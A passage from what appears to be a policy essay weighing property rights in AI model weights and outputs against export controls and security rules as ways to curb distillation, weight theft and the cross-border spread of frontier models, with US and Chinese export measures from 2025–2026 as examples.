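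If AI models wrote 1% of a 12.5-trillion-token web corpus, that would be 125 billion tokens, about four times the estimate above for the three campaigns that Anthropic reported in February. A developer could therefore train on more AI-written text by accident than the companies behind those campaigns collected on purpose, so the amount of such text in a corpus is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

A blanket exemption for public web pages would solve this problem, but a distiller could then have someone post the answers online and collect them from there. A knowledge requirement would avoid that loophole.

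Lawmakers could apply the same idea without creating a property right, as Japan did for limited provision data. A similar rule for AI would let a developer sue a company that trained on its model's answers knowing that someone had obtained them through false identities or stolen credentials. The rule would cover a company that bought saved conversations with that knowledge, which present law probably does not, and it would not affect researchers, customers or honest collectors of web pages. Someone who opened an account honestly and then broke the terms would still face only a contract claim.

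This narrower rule seems better than a right that extends to outputs, because it would deal with most of the conduct developers have documented and cause far less trouble for everyone else. It would still do little against a company that kept its staff, assets and customers beyond the court's reach. Developers have to rely on technical defences against those companies, such as the safeguards Zhou says Anthropic introduced in October to make its models' reasoning harder to extract.

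## Could a right slow the spread of frontier capabilities across borders?

A property right in model weights would do little to slow the spread of frontier models between countries. An owner could enforce it against companies that host, sell or import copies in countries that recognise the right, but not against a foreign developer that trains a similar model and publishes it. Governments that want to stop a model from spreading abroad use export controls, which apply whether or not the owner agrees.

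### The limits of an owner's right

Intellectual property law is territorial. If the United States created a right in weights and China didn't, someone who copied an American model in Shanghai would not infringe the American right. The developer could sue in China for unfair competition, as Douyin did, but the new right would add nothing to its case. An American judgment against a company in Shanghai would also be hard to collect unless the company had assets in the United States or a Chinese court agreed to enforce it.

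Even where a court can act, the developer decides whether to sue, and it has little reason to pay for a lawsuit that mainly protects other people. It may also prefer to sell its model abroad. If a foreign company offered $300 million for a licensed copy, a special right would make the sale safer for the developer, which could sue other companies in countries with the right if the buyer's copy leaked to them. The right might therefore lead developers to send weights to more countries.

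An owner can also sell the whole company. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣智慧, 2026) describes the case of Manus, which developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced plans to buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Both companies wanted the deal, but the Chinese government prohibited it in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. A property right would not have helped the government, since Manus could have sold the right to Meta along with the company.

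### Where a right could still bite

An owner would have the best chance of enforcing the right against companies that do business openly in a country that recognizes it. Hosting platforms are the easiest targets. GitHub acted even on Meta's doubtful copyright claim in 2023, and a clear statutory right with its own takedown procedure would work better. But people could still download the weights from a foreign site. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that compressing Kimi K3.1 Pro to 4 bits per weight shrinks the file from 5.6 terabytes to about 1.4. At one gigabit per second, the full file takes about 12 hours to download and the compressed one about three.

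Running a model that large is harder. The compressed file would fill the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each, so most users would have to rent computers from a cloud provider. If an owner learned that a cloud customer was running stolen weights, it could tell the provider, and a large provider would probably close the account. But cloud providers don't usually know what their customers' files contain, and fingerprints miss altered copies. A law that made providers search for copied models would require them to inspect their customers' private data. People who run smaller models on their own machines don't need a cloud provider.

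Most banks and software firms would avoid building products on a model with disputed ownership. But if a foreign company runs a stolen model and sells Americans access through an API, only the model's answers enter the United States. A right that covers only copying would not cover these sales, so drafters would also have to ban selling services based on an unlawful copy. The owner would then have to prove which model the foreign server was running.

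A rule like the one for chips would let customs officers seize a robot or medical scanner containing a copied model, once the model's owner had bought one of the devices and found the weights in it. But downloads don't pass through customs. In *ClearCorrect v International Trade Commission* (2015), a US appeal court held that the commission's power to block infringing imports covers physical goods, not files sent over the internet. The files in that case were digital models for dental aligners, which a company in Pakistan had sent to Texas. Frontier models are also far too large to run inside a car or scanner, so border seizures would mainly protect makers of small, specialised models.

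### A rival's own release

None of these measures would stop the spread of a model that a rival trained itself. Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, was 93 days behind the leading closed models.

The size of the gap depends on the test. Willison reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model a score of 55 when it launched in October. That was three points below Claude Opus 5.5 but two points above Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. It did less well on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how they perform in real users' sessions. 问舟 reports that it came first among open-weight models there but 13th overall. Three months may therefore understate how far behind it is in everyday work.

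If Anthropic or OpenAI held a right that covers only copying, it would not apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro unless Moonshot had copied their weights, and nobody has shown that it did. Moonshot could hold such a right in its own model, but it published the weights because it wants people to use them.

A right that extended to a model's outputs would give Anthropic a claim if it could prove that Moonshot trained the model on Claude's answers. An American court might then order Hugging Face and American hosting companies to remove the model. People elsewhere could keep using it, so the order would mainly restrict Americans.

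Lawsuits are also slow compared with a three-month lag. Brooktree's case against AMD took about four years, and Douyin won its final ruling almost five years after its rival launched the copied video effect. Courts can issue temporary orders sooner, but such orders can't recall published weights.

### American export controls on weights

Under export controls, the government decides who may receive a technology, and the owner must comply even if it would rather sell. The government doesn't need to show that anyone lost money, and it can act before a transfer happens.

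The Biden administration applied this approach to weights in January 2025. Its "AI diffusion" rule barred developers from transferring the weights of the most advanced models to "non-trusted actors", but did not apply to open-source models, according to Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025). The rule would have added a category for weights to the government's list of controlled items. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, saying it "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. This left the list without a category for weights.

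The Trump administration imposed its own export controls on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and access to them. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

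### What the June order covered

The letter required a licence for any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the two models, according to the text News Times (2026) reproduces from Bloomberg. This requirement covered "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. Harvard Law Review explains that foreign nationals were people who were neither citizens nor lawful residents, and organisations not incorporated in the United States. The definition included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

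The order did not restrict American customers in the United States or Anthropic's other models, and the Commerce Department could still license foreign users. But Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, which its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says was necessary to ensure compliance. The letter had arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, and the company presumably had no quick way to check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users.

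It is less clear whether the government had the legal power to restrict access. Harvard Law Review argues that someone who sends a prompt and gets an answer never receives the model's weights, architecture or source code, so Anthropic has not released technology to them. The export-control bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

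The government could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers. The essay compares this to ordinary software, where the deemed export rules exclude compiled programs even though a skilled person can laboriously work out the source code from them. But handing over the weights probably is a release, so the government has a stronger legal basis for controlling weight files than for controlling answers.

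The government's reasons were also disputed. Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The regulation he cited covers such users in only some countries, but the order applied to foreigners everywhere. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, and said the technique had found only minor software flaws that other public models could find too. In a letter of 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called the order a significant new use of export-control powers. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't need to.

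On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). It withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards and future releases (The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*). Access began to return on 1 July.

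These dates weaken the accusation that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 to make Kimi K3, because Fable was available for only about half of the five weeks between the two models' launches. Moonshot's Randy Xian dated Fable's release to 1 July, but that was the day access returned.

An owner's right could not have had the same effect as the order, because Anthropic wanted foreign customers. But the order also cut off Americans, and for a few days the government was choosing Anthropic's customers. OpenAI had also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

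Like a copy-only right, export controls on weights can't stop a foreign developer from training its own model. Controls on chips can at least make that training more expensive. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits American chip controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese developers are finding ways around them.

### China's draft controls

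China's commerce and science ministries proposed their own controls on 16 October 2026 (商务部, 2026). The draft would add 23 AI technologies to a list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The public could comment until 15 November.

For large models, the controls would cover weights, source code and other core parts, according to Stan (2026), in *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs*. 荣智慧 lists three thresholds, any one of which would make a model restricted:

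- training that took at least 10²⁶ computing operations
- at least 2 trillion parameters (another word for weights)
- a place among the world's ten most capable models

Exports of models trained on what the government classes as "core data" would be banned outright.

The ministry's spokesperson explained the two parts of the open-source exemption in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers would fall outside the controls. A developer open-sourcing a restricted model for the first time would still need a licence, but would get it automatically and almost at once. 荣智慧 therefore expects little effect on the open versions of Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, although both exceed the size threshold. ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds it, but can't use the exemption because it is a closed model.

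Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register before they transfer a listed technology. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. Two weeks later, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which exceeds the size threshold. So far, the rules don't seem to have slowed the release of open models.

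China's draft treats access very differently from the American order. Chinese companies could keep serving foreigners through apps and APIs, even with a restricted model. They would need a licence to install the model on servers abroad, though they could get one automatically if the servers were part of their own cloud. This follows the distinction between proliferation and ordinary commercial diffusion more closely than the American order did. But the draft exempts open releases, which are the main way that Chinese models reach other countries.

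The government could close that route later by refusing to grant licences automatically. AsiaOne cites a July Reuters report that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. A developer's own right would not protect it from such a change. The registration rules already cover assignments of intellectual property to foreigners and licences for its use abroad. If China created a right in weights, officials could use these rules to supervise how owners sold or licensed it.

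### Fewer owners and more retaliation

A government might welcome a right that limited frontier models to a few companies. Lutnick could restrict Fable and Mythos with one letter because one company controlled both. If fifty companies had had models of that quality, the government would have had to write to all of them, including some abroad.

But this also makes everyone else dependent on a few firms and the governments that supervise them. After the June order, a foreign company had good reason to prefer a model it could keep on its own computers. Chinese developers offer such models, and South Korea is already paying for its own model. A right that strengthened American owners could therefore increase demand for their rivals' open-weight models, especially if it raised the price of American ones.

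Other governments may also retaliate. When the Biden administration published its diffusion rule, China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" the same day, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025). After China proposed its draft export controls, the trade expert Wendy Cutler warned that the United States might respond with restrictions, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). The Chinese ministry says the draft isn't aimed at any country. Neither case shows how a government would react to a property right. A right that treated foreign owners equally would probably provoke less anger than an export ban, but a court order removing a Chinese model from American platforms might provoke just as much. The ministry has already objected to American sanctions on Chinese AI companies,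 according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

Countries could also copy the right, as many did when the American chip law offered protection in return. American developers could then sue in more places, but so could Chinese ones. Fedasiuk estimates that Chinese open-source models account for more than half of global AI workloads. If American law protected foreign owners, Moonshot could sue an American start-up that broke the licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It could also set stricter terms for its next model and enforce them against every American host. The right could therefore give Chinese companies more power over American users of their models, even though it was meant to protect America's lead.

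### Which instrument works against which route?

The table compares the two versions of the right with export controls and with security rules, meaning legal duties on developers to protect their weights and watch for misuse of their services.

| Route of spread | Copy-only right | Output-reaching right | Security rules | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or leak of weights | Works against platforms, clouds and companies within a court's reach, but rarely against foreign states | The same, plus claims against anyone who trains on a stolen copy's outputs | The best defence, because they can prevent the theft | Can punish people who send the file abroad, but do little once it has spread |
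| Authorised open release | No effect, because the owner agrees | No effect, because the owner agrees | No effect on weights the developer chooses to publish | Could block a first release, but the 2025 American rule exempted open models and China's draft promises automatic licences |
| Redistribution of fine-tuned weights | Works against identifiable companies that break the licence | The same, plus claims over outputs if the right covers them | Little effect once the original is public | Little effect once the original is public |
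| Distillation | No effect | Gives the owner a claim, but it must prove the training and reach the rival | Account checks and monitoring can reduce it | Can cut off foreign users, on a doubtful legal basis in the United States |
| Independent training | No effect | No effect, unless the rival's corpus contains the owner's outputs | Can slow it slightly by protecting know-how | Controls on chips raise its cost, but controls on weights do nothing |
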